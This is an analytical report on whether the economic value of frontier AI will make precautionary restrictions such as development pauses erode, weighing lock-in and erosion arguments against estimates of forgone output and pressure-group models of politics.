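# Whether AI's economic value makes precautionary restrictions wear away

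## The argument that AI restrictions will erode

A precautionary restriction is a limit that a government places on a technology, or a company places on itself, before anyone has shown that the technology does harm. In artificial intelligence (AI), most proposals for such restrictions concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The best known proposal is a pause, meaning a halt to training or releasing models above some level of capability or computing power. In March 2023, thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, but the companies did not pause.

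Lock-in occurs when a restriction stays in force, or grows stricter, after the reasons for it have weakened. Erosion occurs when a restriction loses force while the risk it addressed remains, because legislators repeal or weaken it, officials stop enforcing it, or technical change makes it ineffective. Since both terms depend on the state of the danger, a fifty-year ban on something that stays dangerous is not lock-in, and repealing a ban after two years because the danger proved small is not erosion. Cases are hard to classify in practice because people who disagree about a restriction usually disagree about the danger as well.

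Anyone deciding whether to back a limit on frontier AI needs to judge whether it is more likely to last too long or to erode too soon. A legislator might favour a two-year pause but see a one-in-five chance that it will last twenty years. The expected length would then be 5.6 years, nearly three times what she wants. A colleague who expects erosion worries instead that the pause will end, on paper or in practice, before safety researchers finish the work that justified it, so he sees less risk in voting for it but also less benefit.

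### Nuclear power and GM crops

People who fear lock-in tend to cite the same few cases, including nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. No US reactor whose construction began after 1978 started up until Vogtle Unit 3, in Georgia, in 2023. Regulators tightened the safety rules, costs rose and orders stopped, although Congress never banned new reactors. How much the rules were to blame is disputed. The restriction has recently begun to loosen, partly because of AI. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* (2025) opposes the US government's fast-tracking of nuclear projects to power data centres.

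Germany did ban nuclear power, although it loosened its plans along the way. World Nuclear News' *A guide* traces the ban from an early plan that limited reactors to an average life of 32 years. In 2010 a new coalition gave older reactors eight more years and newer ones fourteen. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium, which it turned into an accelerated phase-out within the year. The energy crisis of 2022 delayed the last shutdowns only from the end of that year to mid-April 2023, after months of quarrelling within the coalition, according to *It is official* (2023) from OSW, a Warsaw think tank. German law no longer allows new commercial reactors to be licensed, according to *Nuclear installations in Germany* from BASE, the federal nuclear safety office.

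The equivalent in the European Union is the genetically modified (GM) crop. The EU authorised a GM maize, MON 810, in 1998, and according to EUbusiness, a news service on EU affairs, it is the only GM crop that farmers there grow commercially. They planted about 129,000 hectares of it in 2012. By 2022 the area had fallen to 69,910 hectares, all in Spain and Portugal, according to the French monitoring group Inf'OGM. National governments may ban the growing of GM crops on their territory but, EUbusiness reports, not the import or sale of authorised GM seed, so even this restriction is far from complete.

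### The lock-in case

In 2023, during an online debate about pausing AI, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour. The range was a judgement, not a calculation, and is wide enough to be consistent with both concern and scepticism about such a delay.

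Barnett saw three ways this could happen. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, as many have done with human cloning. They could impose a temporary halt and keep extending it, as he thought Germany did after Fukushima. Or regulators could set conditions so strict that they amounted to a ban, which he believed had happened with American nuclear power. He expected extension to be the default, because nobody can yet prove a new AI system safe.

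His own list of past moratoria contains evidence for both sides. A 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and the bans on cloning people show no sign of ending. But biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, and that technique became the foundation of an industry. Above-ground nuclear tests had little commercial value. This pattern is what we would expect if economic value erodes restrictions, but such a short list is weak evidence.

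Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher who had collected cases of societies holding back from valuable technologies, argued later in 2023 that a long halt to AI would be rather ordinary. He suggested that someone in 1978 who learned how few reactors America was about to build would guess that the cause was a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, the nuclear industry stalled while the rest of the economy kept growing. He argued more generally that regulation can stop a single field while society carries on much as before.

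Regulation might not have to be global to stop a technology. Heninger pointed out that most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, it seldom re-forms abroad. Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western countries did, and he attributed their vaccines' weaker performance to the best medical research still being in the West. Once a technology exists, though, other countries can see that it works and copy it, so he thought it much easier to prevent an invention than to prevent its spread. For AI, this means that a restriction is most likely to work before a dangerous capability exists anywhere, which is also when there is the least evidence of danger.

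Heninger granted that simple economic models make powerful AI look hugely valuable to whoever adopts it. But he argued that policymakers know only that somebody is telling them this, and that promoters of other technologies have told them similar things. He also conceded that effective bans take concerted effort and that most of his evidence concerned pauses of about fifty years.

A more recent version of the worry is about what the rules cover more than how long they last. The policy analyst Dean Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he feared "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic" by regulating before anyone understands the technology or its economics. For instance, rules might focus on rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power, or on models when it would be better to regulate companies. This lock-in could happen even if the rules never slowed AI.

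Barnett did not think ordinary law could sustain a ban indefinitely. Any country that abandoned the ban could become enormously rich, and he noted that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, where the gains are far smaller. He thought that maintaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called that conclusion uncertain. According to Scott Alexander's survey of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), most participants also expected any pause to be temporary. Alexander largely agreed, and doubted that voters would tolerate a ban once it applied to their laptops. But California's housing restrictions gave him some doubt. He wrote that people a century ago would have said only a formidable police state could stop Californians from building houses, yet California has more or less done it with planning rules.

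### The erosion case

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, set out the opposing view in 2023. They were asking whether AI could bring explosive economic growth, and considered regulation as one objection. They acknowledged that training a leading model takes a great deal of hardware, which officials can find and count, and that a frightening accident might push governments to act together. But they weighed this against the value of AI that could replace human labour, which they thought orders of magnitude greater than that of any other recent innovation, and the prospect of an overwhelming military advantage.

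Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Governments do coordinate on nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have spread anyway. As a historical parallel, Erdil and Besiroglu cited Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines and blueprints out of the country, and skilled workers left too. Britain then repealed the bans as futile.

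The history of arms control can support either side of this argument. Heninger notes that about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them, and that the largest nuclear test was in 1961. A similar regime for AI would hold back most of the world but exempt the few powers that matter most, so whether it would count as a failure depends on whose AI one fears.

Erdil and Besiroglu judged that regulation was unlikely to block explosive growth but might delay it. This claim is also narrower than a prediction that all restrictions will collapse. A restriction that held for fifteen years and then collapsed would fit both their forecast and Barnett's.

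Two years later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) published a joint essay with fewer qualifications, *The future of AI is already written*. They argued that nuclear energy had been easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric power did the same job at about the same cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries built them. In their view, people can delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but they cannot forgo it. They admitted that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but replied that cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive edge, so one generation's restraint proves little. That is a fair reply, but it leaves very few past cases that could count against them. Much of their other evidence concerns simultaneous invention, such as the two telephone filings that reached the patent office on the same day in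 1876. This suggests that a single inventor's refusal changes little, but it doesn't show how long a law could bind a few large companies.

The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs, and closes with an invitation to apply for work there. Fortune reported that Besiroglu was leaving Epoch AI for the company and that Erdil and Barnett were joining it too. Luke Drago, who also runs an AI company, rejected the essay's determinism in *Technocalvinism* (2025) and argued that people can still choose which kinds of AI to develop first.

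The fullest recent statement of this argument is *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), by Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. Koonin accepts that governments can regulate the uses of AI, in hiring or medicine for example, and confines his argument to limits on developing more capable models. He argues that inspectors would struggle to verify such limits and that states would have strong military reasons to cheat. He also argues that the people who benefit from AI, such as oncologists, farmers, teachers and software developers, are "too broad and too vocal" a group for any administration to resist indefinitely. Heninger could say in 2023 that policymakers had only promises to go on, but Koonin points to benefits already arriving in drug discovery, medical diagnosis and weather forecasting.

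Koonin knows that many Americans dislike AI, but he thinks their anger is overwhelmingly about how companies deploy it, not about whether the United States should stay at the frontier. The two issues are harder to separate than he suggests. He counts AI's energy demand as a complaint about deployment, but a town that rejects a data centre may be rejecting the computers that would train the next model.

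Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, has responded to the kind of objection raised by Alexander's example of Californian houses. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), he acknowledged that New York and San Francisco keep their building limits even though housing there sells for several times what it costs to build. He expected AI to differ because the economic gain would be much larger. If the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing what America forbade, it would probably do so, and America would then be under pressure to follow. His scenario assumes AI that can do nearly all human work, so it applies less to restrictions on weaker systems.

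### The argument in five premises

Together, these writers' claims form an argument with five premises. If all five are true, a restriction on frontier AI will erode while the danger remains.

1. The gains from frontier AI are very large. Slow growth in countries that use the best models freely would count against this. So would signs that older models, which a pause would leave in use, already deliver most of the benefit. What creates pressure is forgone value, the benefits people would have had without the restriction, and that can be much smaller than the value of AI as a whole.

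2. The gains are widely spread. This looks doubtful if profits pool in a few companies while most households notice mainly a higher electricity bill or a lost job.

3. Frontier AI brings military advantage. Armed forces might find that cheaper models serve them just as well. A military exemption would also weaken the premise as a reason to expect erosion, since generals who can train whatever they like have little cause to lobby on behalf of civilian firms.

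4. Those who gain can act on it. Patients whom an untrained model would have cured do not know who they are, and they will not be writing to their representatives. Koonin himself blames the failure of climate agreements on costs that fall on identifiable groups while the benefits are vague and diffuse. His farmers and oncologists look a good deal like the diffuse side of that contest. If studies of lobbying found only AI companies pressing to lift a restriction, the premise would rest on the companies' influence alone.

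5. This pressure outweighs the opposition. The evidence to look for is a restriction that survives after its costs have become plain to voters. Germany came close to supplying it in 2022, when an energy crisis bought the last reactors three and a half months. Barnett and colleagues would answer that Germany had other ways to make electricity. A harder case for them would be a legislature that kept a limit on frontier AI while a rival country without one pulled visibly ahead.

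Even if AI is immensely valuable and decisive in war, the people who want it may not win every political fight over it. The premises also don't establish how soon restrictions would erode. A pause that erodes in its second year may do nothing for safety, but if it holds until its thirtieth, many of the people who stood to gain from ending it will have died.

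## How much value a restriction gives up

The value a restriction gives up depends on what it stops. AI's value has three parts: the benefits of AI already in use, the extra benefits from the next generation of models, and the long-run value of AI that could do most human work. A pause on frontier AI leaves existing models running, but gives up the gains from the next generation and any long-run value that would have arrived sooner without the pause.

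A restriction on use can take away something people already have. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give the example of a law that bars AI from courtrooms or hospitals unless a human supervises it. A hospital that already used AI to read scans without supervision would have to add supervision or stop using it as soon as the law took effect. Under a pause, the same hospital would keep its current software and miss only future improvements.

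### Forgone output

One way to measure the loss is to compare the economy's output with and without the restricted systems, and add up the gap over the life of the restriction:

F = ∫₀ᵀ [Y₁(t) − Y₀(t)] dt

Here F is forgone output and T is the restriction's length in years. Y₁(t) is yearly output at time t if companies may build and use the restricted systems, and Y₀(t) is yearly output if they may not. For a pause, Y₀ includes everything existing models contribute, which can keep growing as more people learn to use them.

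The table applies the formula to an economy that would grow by 2 per cent a year without the restricted systems. The growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts. Each figure is a percentage of annual output when the restriction begins.

| Length of restriction | 2.5% growth with the systems | 5% growth with the systems | 30% growth with the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.25% | 1.5% | 13% |
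| Five years | 6.6% | 41% | 508% |
| Ten years | 28% | 183% | 3,767% |

In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's, a one-year restriction would cost between $74 billion and $4 trillion. The loss rises much faster than the length of the restriction, because the gap between the restricted and unrestricted economies widens every year. Extending a restriction from five years to ten more than quadruples the loss in every column, and the first year accounts for less than 1 per cent of the ten-year total. If political pressure grows with lost output, a restriction should be safest when it is new, and the erosion argument should be stronger against long bans than against short pauses.

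The formula covers only the output lost while the restriction is in place, although the economy would still be behind afterwards. After ten years in the 5 per cent case, yearly output would be a quarter lower than it could have been, and catching up would take time. The formula also leaves out the harm that the restriction was supposed to prevent. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain. Forgone output is the gross cost of a restriction, before subtracting the value of the harm it prevents, so a restriction could be worth having even if that cost is very large.

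### Benefits people already have

Official output figures largely miss what people gain from free chatbots. To estimate this gain, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a payment, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 to give them up for that long, up from $98 in July 2025. Across all users, the total was $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. A July 2026 update, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, put the total at $183 billion.

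These sums are far larger than what consumers pay. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a consumer benefit of $97 billion for 2024, while four leading providers had about $7 billion in US revenue, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The offers in such surveys are hypothetical, and people may answer differently with real money at stake. But the method could also understate the total, because 12 per cent of users refused even $500 and the calculation ignores any value above that.

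Many users value AI tools much less than the average suggests. The median in March 2026 was only about $11, so half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for that amount or less. A pause would also let users keep those tools.

The survey gives a rough idea of what newer models add. Total value rose by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026, and the Stanford lab estimates that about $31 billion of that would have occurred without any growth in the number of users, because each user reported a higher value. Better models probably account for some of this increase, but habit might too. From March to July, value per user fell slightly even though models kept improving. There is little sign here that households would miss a single generation of upgrades. Businesses might miss it more, but the survey leaves out their gains.

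In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI had so far had only a small effect on productivity across the economy. They thought the recent rise in productivity growth mostly reflected earlier causes. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, but the economists still expected it to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

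### Forecasts for the next decade

The best-known low forecast comes from Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent in total over ten years. Apollo Academy (2026), an investment firm's research site, lists his assumptions as a narrow range of affected tasks, slow adoption and little reorganisation of work. If output rose by the same proportion, evenly over the decade, the yearly gains would add up to about 4 per cent of one year's output, a seventh of the smallest ten-year figure in the table above.

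Other economists have reached higher figures using similar methods. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but got a much higher result, which Apollo Academy gives as 2 to 6 per cent over ten to twenty years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* traces the difference to their inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected 1.5 per cent by 2035. A survey-based estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis is harder to reconcile with Acemoglu's, because it implies that AI had already raised productivity by 1.1 per cent between 2022 and 2024, more than he expected from a whole decade.

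The low forecasts are a weaker guide to the value a pause would give up than they seem. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that they consider only the capabilities of recent models. They are mostly forecasts of what people will do with existing AI, which a pause would leave alone. Acemoglu's forecast could be exactly right about the models of 2024 and still give a legislator no information about the models of 2028.

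Newer estimates allow for improvements in AI models and vary much more widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models three paths for the US economy to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 per cent a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The researchers also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fitted a scenario between these two, in which AI raises GDP by 8 per cent by 2030 and cuts cognitive employment by 4 per cent.

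Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within the next ten to fifteen years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. They nonetheless describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI.

Moll and Imas's baseline is close to the table's 5 per cent column, but even if they are right, that column probably overstates what a pause would give up. Their figure covers all AI, including the gains still to come from existing models, which a pause would keep. Suppose those models alone would lift growth from 2 to 3 per cent. A ten-year pause would then give up 125 per cent of a year's output instead of 183 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of how the gains divide between existing and future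 models, and that division may matter more to the politics of a pause than the overall growth rate does.

### AI that could do most human work

The very large estimates in this debate are for AI that can replace human workers across most of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single year. They give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by such growth, will happen by the end of this century.

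Their main argument is that AI could remove a limit on ordinary growth, which is that a country can reinvest its output in more machines but can't quickly make more workers. If AI could do the workers' jobs, reinvestment would expand the workforce too, and some of the new workers would do research that made everything else more productive. In their simplest model, output is Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of capital (now including AI workers) and β measures how strongly output responds to more capital. Growth accelerates without limit if β plus the long-run response of technology to research effort exceeds 1. Based on past American data, that response is about 0.32, so β must be above 0.68. If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubled output, β would be 1.

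A second calculation assumes no technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that enough computing power to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved and invested a fifth of its income could grow by 30 per cent a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times what Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though hardware keeps getting cheaper.

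Erdil and Besiroglu also considered AI that could do only some tasks. Suppose a fraction f of tasks still needs people while automation makes the rest almost free. Assuming that tasks depend on one another to a moderate degree, output rises by a factor of 1/f², so automating 90 per cent of tasks would raise it a hundredfold. By the same formula, restrictions on the use of very capable AI could give up a great deal of output. A law that reserved half of all tasks for people would limit the increase to fourfold. Erdil and Besiroglu put less weight on this argument than on their others because it treats AI labour as practically unlimited, whereas they estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

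Shulman's estimate is more extreme. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he started from the human brain's power use of about 20 watts. He estimated that the solar energy people could sustainably collect on Earth would power some 50,000 brain-equivalent AI systems for every living person. Hiring that much skilled labour at today's wages would cost more than $50 billion a year per person. This figure is a better measure of capacity than of value, since wages would fall if labour became so abundant.

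Shulman also answered the objection that decades of better computers have not sped up growth. He argued that computers have done only a small share of the economy's tasks, so a shortage of other inputs soon limited the value of extra computing. Historically, each doubling of computing raised the industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects the ratio of revenue doublings to computing doublings to climb towards one or beyond as AI becomes able to replace people. This ratio would be useful to watch because it could rise well before national growth does.

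Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts similar reasoning into a simulation that anyone can run online. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which automate tasks and raise output, and the economy reinvests part of the extra output in AI. Users can change how much AI depends on human help, or how quickly companies can build new capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out limits on training data and assumes a fixed set of tasks. The model also solves for the choices of a benevolent planner concerned with the whole economy's long-term consumption, so its results are closer to what an economy could do than to what investors and governments would do.

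Other growth economists expect growth to be limited by tasks that are hard to automate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises recent work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, but growth stays slower because the rest of the economy depends on the remaining human labour, which improves slowly. Jones calls the tasks that limit growth "weak links". He is also one of the economists behind Anthropic's scenarios, where growth reaches 15 per cent in the extreme case, so an economist can believe in weak links and still take very fast growth seriously.

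Even if the forecasts of explosive growth are right, the value a pause gives up depends on when AI capable of producing that growth would otherwise have arrived. The table's 30 per cent column applies only if it would have arrived almost as soon as the restriction began. If it were decades away, a five-year pause in the 2020s would give up little during those five years, although it might delay the boom.

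A richer society might also be more willing to give up consumption for safety. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell said economists usually expect this because each extra bit of consumption matters less as people get richer, and they have more to lose by dying. Spending on medicine has tended to follow that pattern, so economic growth could strengthen support for limits on AI. But Trammell thinks new products could reverse the effect if they were desirable enough. Someone offered an immortality pill, for example, might accept a good deal of risk to get it.

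### Whether policymakers can see the loss

Heninger objected that policymakers cannot distinguish AI's promised gains from those promised for other technologies. A restriction makes this harder because the economy with the restricted systems never exists, so officials can observe Y₀ but must rely on other people's claims about Y₁.

Part of the objection is out of date, because a policymaker who doubted in 2023 that AI worked can now check. AI has since resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids, and more than half of American adults use generative AI. Companies are also backing their forecasts with enormous investments in data centres.

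But proof that AI works does not show how much richer the next model would make anyone. Moll and Imas accept that AI works and still forecast growth at a fraction of the rate Amodei describes. The scenarios for 2030 run from less than half a point of extra growth to 15 per cent a year, and productivity statistics don't yet help to choose between them. Heninger's objection therefore still applies to the long-run value of AI, where the largest sums are. It applies less to the next generation of models, because a company that has just upgraded once has some basis for guessing what another upgrade would be worth.

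### Slow organisations

A restriction may also give up less value in the short run than the models' abilities suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in the models. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier described AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

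There is good evidence of such bottlenecks in software, the industry where AI has perhaps gone furthest. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 companies. AI assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the companies' output of finished software rose by less. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer, and more work was sent back for revision.

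If organisations need years to absorb a new model, a pause would give up little output in its early years. If growth is 5 per cent without a pause and 2 per cent with one, and each advance takes three years to affect output, a five-year pause would forgo about 6 per cent of a year's output while it lasted, compared with 41 per cent if advances affected output immediately. Much of the remaining loss would come after the pause ended, as its delayed effects reached companies. This is encouraging for anyone worried about early erosion, because voters would feel little during the pause, and by the time they felt the rest, lifting it could no longer help.

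The delay could shrink if companies spent the pause catching up with the models they already had. It could also be followed by a sudden jump in AI's value. Trammell gives the example of a colleague who must write him an email and then discuss it on a call. An AI that can write the email may save her no time, because she needs to know its contents for the call, but an AI that could do both would save all of it. If many jobs are like this, AI's gains will come later than its abilities suggest and then arrive abruptly, and a pause that began just before the jump would give up a lot of value from the start. Better models might also relieve some bottlenecks directly, for example by writing code that needs fewer corrections and so spends less time in review.

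Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think slowing change can provide valuable time, but they do not use their argument to recommend a pause. They object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

### Falling prices

Existing AI abilities would still be getting cheaper when a pause began. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to the cost of real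 work.

Benjamin Dichter points out in CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) that much useful work needs only a good enough model applied thousands of times, which gives users a reason to care less about the next model. Prices also fall fastest just after a new ability appears, at an initial rate of about 75-fold a year. The last models released before a pause could therefore become affordable to far more users in the pause's first year, which would raise output without breaking the rules.

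How much value a pause gives up depends on what it forbids. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, notes that frontier models outperform older ones and that the cost of running a model at any given level of performance is falling. Much of this saving comes from new models such as GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than from running o3 on cheaper chips, so a ban on training all new models would block it. A limit on capability alone would leave companies free to build cheaper versions of what they already had.

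Consumers' behaviour suggests that most care more about having AI than about having the best model. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, analysed card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9 per cent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Those who paid were very sensitive to price and saw the services as increasingly close substitutes. They switched more often around major model releases, so some notice improvements. But if a pause applied to every company at once, no rival would have a better model to switch to.

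Dichter also argues that cheaper AI leads people to spend more on it in total. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who saw that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. But much of the extra spending could go to older models, so it need not raise demand for frontier models. A better reason to think falling prices increase the value a pause gives up is that the next model would get cheaper too. An ability that only a few companies could afford at its release might reach almost everyone within a year or two, and a pause would give up that wider use as well as the initial breakthrough.

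## How economic gains become political pressure

People can miss out on large gains because of a restriction without doing anything about it. Those missed gains can lead to a change in the restriction only if people notice them, blame the restriction, organise together and reach an official with the power to change it.

If a government stops companies from releasing models above a certain level of ability, a company with a finished model notices the loss immediately and knows the cause. A software firm that had planned to use the model notices some months later, when its costs don't fall. The firm's customers, who would have had a better product for less money, probably never notice. A ban on training would make the loss even harder to see, since even the AI company could only guess what the untrained model would have done.

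People who notice a loss may not blame the restriction for it. If a pause slowed economic growth by half a percentage point, voters could blame interest rates, tariffs or the president. Suppose people noticed a quarter of a $200 billion annual loss and blamed the restriction for half of that. Only $25 billion of the loss would then give anyone a reason to organise against the restriction.

Those who do organise will find it easier to stop a new law than to repeal an old one. A bill in the United States has to pass several veto points, which are stages, such as a committee or a floor vote, where one body can stop it. Opponents of a restriction have to win at all of them to repeal it once it is law, but at only one to block it beforehand. So an industry that regularly defeats bills might still fail to remove a restriction already in force. It might have more success with the agency that enforces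 the law, which can often grant exemptions or inspect less without Congress's approval.

### Competing pressure groups

Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) gives a reason to expect more resistance to more wasteful policies. It models politics as a contest between a group that gains from a policy and a group that pays for it. Both groups spend time and money on pressure, such as lobbying and advertising, and the policy depends on how much pressure each produces. Each group adds pressure until another dollar of it would bring its members less than a dollar. The policy settles where neither group could do better by changing its spending, given what the other spends.

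A restriction's deadweight cost is the amount by which its opponents' loss exceeds its supporters' gain. Suppose a restriction on AI costs its opponents $200 billion a year and is worth $60 billion to its supporters, for a deadweight cost of $140 billion. If better models raise the opponents' loss to $400 billion, they have more reason to press for repeal, while the supporters have no more to defend than before. Becker found that a higher deadweight cost encourages pressure from those who lose and discourages it from those who gain. In these terms, the erosion argument is that AI progress keeps raising the deadweight cost of any limit.

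But the supporters' gain includes any harm that the restriction prevents. If people valued that protection at $300 billion, the same restriction would bring a net gain of $100 billion, and Becker's reasoning would favour keeping it. He thought a single theory could explain both why governments correct market failures and why they favour the powerful, since both result from the same contest. On this theory, the restrictions least likely to last are those that cost more than they are worth, which are also the ones people fear will become locked in. If a restriction erodes while the danger remains, there must be some further cause. Voters might underrate the danger, or the people the restriction protects might be unable to apply pressure, as is true of the many people not yet born whom a limit on dangerous AI would protect.

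A simpler contest than Becker's makes it possible to attach numbers. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the pressure, and each side spends whatever is in its own interest. The chance that the restriction survives is then:

P = B / (B + eL)

Here B is what the restriction is worth to its supporters, L is what it costs its opponents, and e is how much pressure the opponents get from each dollar, relative to the supporters. If the two sides are equally effective, e is 1, and the restriction, worth $60 billion to its supporters and costing its opponents $200 billion, has a 23 per cent chance of surviving. If the opponents are only a tenth as effective, the same restriction has a 75 per cent chance.

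Competing interest groups seldom win everything they want. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago school economist, argued in 1976 that politicians favour a group only until the support they gain from one more concession equals the support they lose elsewhere. If he was right, opponents of an AI restriction would probably win exemptions and postponements well before they won repeal.

### Why widely shared gains produce little organised action

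*Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (2008) points out that in Becker's model, a group's ability to produce pressure depends partly on how well it controls free-riding among its members. The economist Mancur Olson explained the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign gets a restriction lifted, everyone who was losing money because of it benefits, including those who did nothing to help. A member therefore has a financial reason to act alone only if her own share of the gain is larger than the cost of acting. That may well be true of someone in a group of five, but it is almost never true of anyone in a group of millions.

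Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson thought they usually did so by offering benefits that only members could get. A farmer might join an association for its cheap insurance, and the association could then spend part of his dues on lobbying. Users of AI have no obvious equivalent, since using the same product doesn't make them members of an organisation.

Suppose a restriction costs 150 million users $1,000 each and five firms $10 billion each, a total of $200 billion a year. A campaign against it would cost $100 million and raise the chance of repeal by two percentage points. The table counts only one year's losses and assumes that each dollar given to the campaign raises the chance of repeal by the same amount.

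| | 150 million users | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per member | $1,000 | $10 billion |
| Loss to the whole group | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected return to the group per dollar spent | $30 | $10 |
| Expected return to one member per dollar that member spends | $0.0000002 | $2 |

As a group, the users lose three times as much as the firms, and if they could act together, the campaign would return thirty times its cost. But a user who gives a dollar gets back a five-millionth of a dollar, while any one of the firms could pay for the whole campaign and expect to double its money.

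If the users lost the whole $200 billion and the firms lost nothing, the total would be the same, but nobody would have a financial reason to pay for the campaign. The campaign would go ahead if only the firms lost money, even though the total would be three quarters smaller. Losses can therefore be widespread without creating strong political pressure. A broad group can usually be expected to be less vocal, although Koonin describes AI's beneficiaries as both broad and vocal.

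Users can still matter as voters, because voting takes little effort and politicians may act on what voters might do. A company can also make it easier for its users to complain. In March 2024 the video app TikTok urged its American users to phone Congress about a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Users flooded congressional offices with calls, but the House passed the bill days later by 352 votes to 65. This is only one case, and national security was at issue, but it shows that a popular product and an easy way to complain may not be enough to stop a restriction.

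A small group can prevail against a majority. *Investing in Influence*, a working paper on lobbying, argues that interest groups, by persuading officials at various levels of government, make policies differ systematically from what most people want. For AI, the five firms' $50 billion could therefore affect policy more than the users' $150 billion, even if most users preferred to keep the restriction.

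### How a restriction changes its own politics

So far, this report has treated the two sides of the contest as fixed, but a restriction that lasts will change them. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 1993 that policies shape politics as well as result from it. They give people money, jobs and legal rights, and those people may then organise to defend the policies. When a policy creates groups and habits that keep it in place, the process is called self-reinforcing feedback.

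A pause on frontier AI would require inspectors, testing laboratories and lawyers, many of whom would lose work if the pause ended. Companies selling older models might also come to support it, since no newer model could displace theirs. But Galvin and Thurston warn in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* against assuming that a new policy will build its own support, because some policies never take hold and others unravel.

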